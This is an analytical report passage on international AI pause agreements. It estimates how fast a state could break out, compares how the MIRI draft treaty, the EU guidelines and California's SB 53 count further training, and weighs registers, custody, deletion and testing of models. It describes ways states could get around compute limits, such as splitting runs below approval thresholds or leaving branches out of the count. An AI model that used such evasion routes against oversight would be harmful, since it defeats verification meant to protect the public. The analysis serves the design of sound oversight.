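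The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a covert project would stay undetected and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that China wouldn't find one worth starting. A reader replied that China might start one anyway, because signing the agreement slows the United States whether or not the covert project succeeds. This is a fair objection to the conclusion about motives, but it doesn't make the project any faster. The reader also goes too far in treating the 10 percent as too low, since it is the chance that a covert project would win, not the chance that China would start one.

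### Setting the limit by time

A proposal posted online in September 2026 takes the Iran deal as its starting point. It would choose a breakout time first and set the permitted models and chips to match, rather than estimate the breakout time that an agreement leaves. It defines the danger line as AI that improves itself without human help or can carry out biological attacks, and calls for at least two to three years between the best permitted model and that line. This margin is meant to keep the real interval likely to be a year even if the estimate is wrong.

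The argument is that progress speeds up as models become able to do more of the research. A model that is 80 percent of the way to being dangerous may be harmless, but the last 20 percent takes less time than the 20 percent before it. The proposal is therefore to delete the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5.1. If a more efficient training method leaked during the pause, the overseers could delete more models to restore the breakout time.

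In the worked example, with the central inputs, a breakout time of two years requires limiting the state to about 26,000 H100-equivalents. If the base model were deleted and the state had to repeat its pretraining, the limit could be about 52,000. Deleting the checkpoint therefore adds about as much breakout time as halving the number of chips. The proposal includes a similar guess, that GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be as close to danger as an earlier model with twice as many.

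Deletion would be worth less than this in practice. Instead of starting from random weights, the state could use the best open-weight model, which is several months behind the frontier, and it might have kept a copy of the deleted model. The proposal also gives no way to calculate the interval on which everything else depends, and its choice of models to delete is based on its author's instinct. An agreement would need a method that both sides accepted, and they would have a lot of room to disagree, since estimates for a single target range from 88 to 618 days.

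### A window that closes during a pause

Gan's shrinking catch-up time comes from a model in which the follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap to the leader

The second term is diffusion, the ideas and methods that reach the follower from the leader. It closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap every month, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and fades as it draws level. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, catching up takes

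T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

This is why a follower six months behind can need 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. The follower starts at the leader's old pace, mostly by using borrowed ideas, and slows as it has less left to borrow. For catch-up to take twice as long as the lag, u has to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. In the full model, where research accelerates, that share is 81 percent.

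Gan calculated that percentage from two of the AI Futures Project's judgments, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up, by finding how much diffusion would make them consistent. He didn't measure it directly. If catch-up still takes 12 months, diffusion's share of the progress falls from 94 percent for a four-month lag to 58 percent for an eight-month one. Measured lags between open and closed models span much of this four-to-eight-month range.

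During the pause, both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Under the square-root rule, the follower's potential research speed therefore doubles every year. If it breaks the agreement after two years, its own research starts four times as fast as it would have on the first day, so catching up takes 5.74 months instead of 12. Stopping the growth in chips would remove this effect, but in the model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the countries agree about research.

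The shrinking window matters because both countries have to pay for inspections. In Gan's baseline, once the window falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating. That happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worth signing. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan describes as illustrative.

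A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, much sooner than in the baseline, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A state that concentrates its companies' chips on one project may be closer to this case than to the baseline.

### What the estimates disagree about

In all three approaches, AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's calibration, for example, research with the same compute is ten times as fast when AI matches the best human scientists as when it first automates programming.

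Much of the difference between months and a decade comes from the capability level each estimate uses as its endpoint. Gan's follower only has to reach the level at which the leader paused, which someone has already achieved using methods that can spread. Plan A's covert project has to go well past the best permitted AI, with few existing methods to borrow. The September proposal sets the endpoint at the level where AI becomes dangerous, which may be just beyond the permitted models or far beyond them.

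Plan A and Gan's formula also differ on how much a shortage of chips slows a project. Plan A relies on this effect because chips are much easier to control than ideas. In Gan's formula, a shortage matters less for a country that is only catching up. If inspectors cut the follower's chips to a hundredth, its own research becomes ten times slower and u rises from 3.9 to 39, but catch-up in the simple constant-speed version only goes from 12 months to about 28, because most of the progress was borrowed. This probably overstates how well ideas can replace chips, since diffusion in the model continues at full strength however little compute the follower has. A borrowed training method still needs a training run, and the 10²⁶ FLOP of RL in the worked example would take 1,000 chips more than 30 years at 10 percent utilisation.

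The other dispute is over permitted models. Plan A would make the AI that companies train under the agreement available to everyone and rely on monitoring to stop a covert project from using it for research. The September proposal would instead remove the strongest models, so that there is less to misuse or build on. If a strong model mainly helps engineers write code and build environments, it affects only the shorter parts of the central estimate, and monitoring its use may be enough. If it can find training methods that need a tenth of the compute, the 117 days of RL become 12, and leaving the model available could remove most of the warning time the agreement was meant to provide.

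## Setting limits and warning signs that count existing models

A government that wants to preserve its warning time has to limit the further training of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Three sets of rules written in 2025 cover further training, and each uses a different measure of compute. A draft treaty limits the compute added to an existing model, European guidelines use the ratio of the added compute to the original compute, and a Californian law uses the sum of the two.

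### A draft treaty that limits the added training

A draft treaty from November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, even continued pretraining. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval. For approval, the state must hand over its training code, data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.

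Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. Their limit for new models is slightly below what DeepSeek used for V3, to leave a margin for better training methods. They set a lower limit for post-training because strong models already exist. They count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have published weights, so an agreement can't stop people from using them, but it might stop anyone from improving them much. Reaching the 10²² FLOP threshold would take 16 H100s about a week, which is more compute than a hobbyist would use by accident.

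The limits apply to each run, and none of the draft's articles adds successive runs together. A thousand post-training runs of 10²³ FLOP each would total 10²⁶ FLOP without any of them breaking the limit. Each would need inspectors' approval, so inspectors could stop the series partway, but runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. The draft's definition of a training run includes repeated self-play and training in planned stages, so an inspector could argue that a series of small runs is really one large run. A treaty shouldn't depend on that argument, and could instead set one limit on the total compute used to further train a model and every version made from it.

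The draft's rules on chips close part of this gap. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, where inspectors monitor how the owner uses it. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about ten weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP and about 200 years to reach 10²⁶.

### European guidelines that use a ratio

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. If its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must assess and reduce that risk, report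 serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission takes this as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk. If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

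The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything that developer does to the model after the main pretraining run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. In most cases, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes. But if the model poses systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the company takes on all the duties for such models.

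An earlier draft of the guidelines used a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. A limit that low would have made many companies that adapt large models count as providers. The ratio avoids this, but it allows more added training as models grow.

### A Californian law that uses the sum

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. The law doesn't limit the amount of training, but developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model above the threshold, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents.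 Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The compute count is less clear when one organisation continues training another's model. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. This could mean only the compute the second organisation adds, or it could also include the original training run.

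An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was clearer on this point. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered a new model made by fine-tuning a covered one using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out many of SB 1047's stricter requirements.

### Which governments and militaries the rules cover

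Only the draft treaty would bind governments directly. Each member would promise not to exceed the limits or let anyone in its territory do so. Military projects would not be exempt, although inspectors could have less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring there. The treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The treaty has no members, however, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

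The EU AI Act regulates products. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a secret government project might never put its model on the market. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

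SB 53 covers only five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A state law can't generally regulate the federal government's own operations, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that gave its model to a federal project might not have to publish a report, because providing a model to someone else mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as a release under the law.

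SB 53 could still produce some useful information before a takeover. Large developers must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models to California, normally every three months. American officials might learn from these summaries that a strong unreleased model exists, even if the public has never heard of it. A foreign analyst would learn little from them, because they are confidential and needn't include training compute.

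### The same training under each rule

The table applies each rule to DeepSeek-R1, Cursor's Composer 2, and the worked example, in which a state adds 10²⁶ FLOP of RL to a base model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute share for Composer 2 comes from Cursor. The table assumes that each base model existed before the treaty took effect.

| Rule | Worked example | Composer 2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
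| Draft treaty (added compute per run) | Banned, at 1,000 times the limit | Banned, at about 170 times the limit if done in one run | Allowed, perhaps with approval |
| EU guidelines (added compute as a share of the original) | No new provider, at 20% | Cursor becomes a provider, at about 300% | No new provider, at about 5% of chip time |
| SB 53 (total compute) | Covered, at 6 times the threshold | Not covered, at about a quarter of the threshold | Not covered, at about a thirtieth of the threshold |

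In the worked example, whether a company that took over the base model would become a provider depends on whether it can estimate the model's original training compute. With an estimate, it could add up to 1.67 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the one-third rule made it a provider, which is two and a half times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the whole of GPT-5. If it couldn't estimate the original compute, its limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the RL in the example would use 30 times that amount.

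SB 53 covers the base model in the example before any RL begins, so the state crosses no new threshold by adding more compute. Coverage is less certain if a separate organisation does the RL and the law counts only the compute that organisation adds. The 10²⁶ FLOP of RL in the example would then be exactly at the threshold, and the law applies only above it.

R1 is the harder case for the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that its total training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over their limit for a new model, but a state that already had V3 could have made R1 legally. The corrected estimate for R1-Zero's RL is between 6 × 10²¹ and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, so that run may have needed approval. R1's own training took about two-fifths as many chip-hours as R1-Zero's RL. If the chips worked at the same efficiency, it used less than 10²² FLOP and needed no approval.

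Other parts of the treaty might have stopped DeepSeek. The draft restricts research that would greatly improve training methods, and it limits runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list. But the research behind R1 is now public, and the list doesn't apply to smaller runs.

The rules differ because they have different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to prevent large improvements to existing models, so they limit how much training a state adds. The Commission has to decide which of two companies is responsible for a modified model, so the relative size of their contributions matters. California wants information from the developers of the largest models, so total training is a reasonable test. Breakout time depends instead on how much more training a state needs to reach its target.

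The rules also differ in how early they could warn a rival. In the worked example, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 10 percent utilisation take 117 days to finish the RL. The run passes the draft treaty's post-training limit in under three hours. It would have passed SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold after 35 days, with 82 days left. It never reaches a third of the base model's compute, so a threshold set there would give no warning. A low limit on added compute therefore gives by far the earliest warning, if inspectors can detect the run and recognise it as RL. That may be harder than recognising pretraining, because RL looks more like ordinary inference.

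### The case for limiting compute

A developer can calculate the compute of a planned run before starting it, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The Commission also favors compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but the most suitable one for now.

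Compute also depends on equipment that governments can track. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, though clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Model weights and new training methods have no comparable supply chain.

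*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could show that it had kept to a limit. The data centre would record what its chips did, and inspectors would check samples, for example by running some of the work again. If the checked work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a large secret training run. But this requires a data centre that both countries trust with each other's software, and most of the methods in the report need years of development.

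### The case against

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) accepts that a cap on training compute wouldn't pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models below the cap.

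Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry especially about discoveries that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because these could come with little warning, so their treaty restricts research as well as training. Enforcing the research restrictions would require governments to track thousands of researchers, including about 5,000 at the leading AI companies.

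These objections are strongest against limits on total compute. R1 used a thirtieth of the compute at which SB 53 applies, and GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. A limit on added compute has more room for error in the worked example, because the RL uses 1,000 times the treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP. If the compute needed for RL also fell threefold each year, it would take just over six years to drop below that limit. For a nearer target that needs only 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, it would take about two years. But the threefold figure comes from pretraining and may not apply to RL.

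Limits on training also don't stop a state from running a model it already has for longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues accept this. In August 2025, they judged that running existing models wouldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence, and said that if that changed, controls on inference would be more invasive. They use this as an argument for stopping early. Their judgment is more than a year old and predates Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, so a new agreement would need a fresh assessment of whether it could safely leave inference unrestricted.

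Compute is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of a model's capability. A government that sees a run pass 10²³ FLOP knows that someone is seriously trying to improve a model, but it needs other information to judge how close that model was to the target.

### A register of existing models

The draft treaty requires states to register their chip clusters every 90 days, but not the models they already have. A register of models would fill this gap. It could record each model's pretraining compute, the amount of RL, which earlier checkpoints the company kept, and where the copies are. Inspectors would then know how much completed training a state could build on, including training in models it had never released.

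Companies would reveal some of their most valuable secrets by declaring their models, and thieves who stole the register would know where to look. Companies could reduce this risk by declaring a hash, a short code calculated from the file, instead of the weights themselves. Inspectors could later use the hash to confirm that a model was the declared one. But even a tiny change to the weights produces a different hash, so inspectors couldn't use hashes to show that an unfamiliar file is a slightly altered copy of a declared model.

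The main difficulty is knowing whether the register is complete. Inspectors could compare it with records of past chip use, since a company that had used a large cluster for three months without declaring a model would have to explain why. But those records may no longer exist, and the company could plausibly blame failed runs. Interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers may help more. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to work, and neither depends on new technology. The register would be most reliable if companies started it before an agreement gave them a reason to hide anything.

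An appendix to the draft treaty proposes a more modest first step, in which the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would describe each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but would not include its weights. They would help an analyst estimate the starting point for continued training, although a state might leave out its best unreleased model.

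### Custody and deletion

If companies kept their strongest weights only in secure data centres under joint monitoring, inspectors might notice when someone tried to copy them or load them onto a training cluster. In the central breakout estimate, the handover and building the practice tasks take 44 days before the main RL starts. A warning at the handover could therefore come more than a month before training reached any limit on compute.

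Custody would be expensive to run and inconvenient for the companies. They use these weights every day to serve customers and train new versions, so inspectors would have to pick out suspicious transfers from many legitimate ones. Keeping the models in a few places would also give attackers fewer, more valuable targets. The data centres would be on the state's own territory, so it could expel the inspectors and take the weights, though the rival would at least know that a breakout had begun.

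Deleting a model would remove the starting point for continued training instead of monitoring it. In the worked example, deletion adds about as much breakout time as halving the number of chips. It would also end every use of the model, including medical research and ordinary office work. Neither deletion nor monitoring affects hidden copies or models with published weights, so an agreement would have to deal with the best open-weight models first.

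### Tests of permitted models

Testing a permitted model can show how far it is from a target more directly than counting its FLOP. The draft treaty lets its technical body test models that states train within the limits, and use the results to decide whether to change those limits. As written, this power covers models from declared training under the agreement, but it doesn't clearly cover the older and larger models that would be a state's best starting points. This seems to be an oversight, because the commentary on the same article says the technical body should watch for new prompting methods that make old models more capable.

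For a breakout estimate, inspectors should also give each model a short trial of RL, because a model's score before RL doesn't reliably predict its score afterwards. They would need chips, practice tasks and experts for every subject that worries them. The trial would produce a more capable model, so inspectors would have to run it in a secure facility and delete the model afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart list three problems with testing another country's model: confirming that it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making sure the tests work. They expect technical solutions to help with the first two but say that the science of testing is still at an early stage. A high score is stronger evidence than a low one, since a model may fail a test because the inspectors didn't find the right way to use it.

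### One total for each family of models

Cumulative accounting would close the gap left by limits on separate runs. Each model would have a running total of all the training it had received since the agreement began, and every version made from it would inherit that total. Inspectors could then detect a large project even if the state had divided it into small runs. The added work would be mostly record-keeping and audits, but the records would also have to include small runs that now need no approval.

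The compute total should include every branch of a model's training and any model trained to teach another. Otherwise, a state could do most of its training outside the count. If it starts five equal RL runs from one checkpoint and only the version it keeps is counted, four-fifths of the compute used in those runs is left out. The total would also miss the training of specialist models like those used to train DeepSeek's V3.2.

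Even a complete total would treat all FLOP alike, counting 10²³ FLOP of continued pretraining on web text the same as 10²³ FLOP of RL on weapons research. The total would also depend on the state's declarations, unless inspectors could match them to its chip use.

### Limits that tighten as models improve

If a limit stays fixed, breakout time can shrink as permitted models improve. If tests show that a state would need only half as much further training as before, the number of chips it can use without inspection would have to fall by roughly half to keep the RL time the same. The permitted size of a run would also have to fall, so that a series of legal improvements couldn't bring a model just short of the target.

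If the limits fell threefold each year to match estimated efficiency gains, the draft treaty's post-training limit would drop from 10²³ FLOP to the present approval threshold of 10²² in just over two years. The limit for new models would reach that threshold in a little over four. Companies would gradually lose the right to do training that had been legal when they planned it. The size limit for unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency continued to improve. They would rather slow the research than keep lowering the limits.

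In an emergency, the draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. The council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The country with more to lose from a lower limit could therefore withhold approval until the change lapses. An agreement could avoid this by scheduling reductions that take effect automatically unless both countries vote to keep the existing limits. The schedule would depend on a forecast of progress, so it could lower the limits too quickly or too slowly.

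A country outside the agreement might also catch up while it is in force, and members would then want to leave in time to respond. Finke recommends four months' notice, based partly on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about that long. This assumes that the outsider has to build a data centre. On the low breakout estimate, a country that already had 100,000 suitable chips and a strong base model could finish in 88 days. A member that gave notice on the first day would not yet be free to resume training. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice and makes a departing country give up its large chip clusters, so its members would have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or force to stop the outsider.
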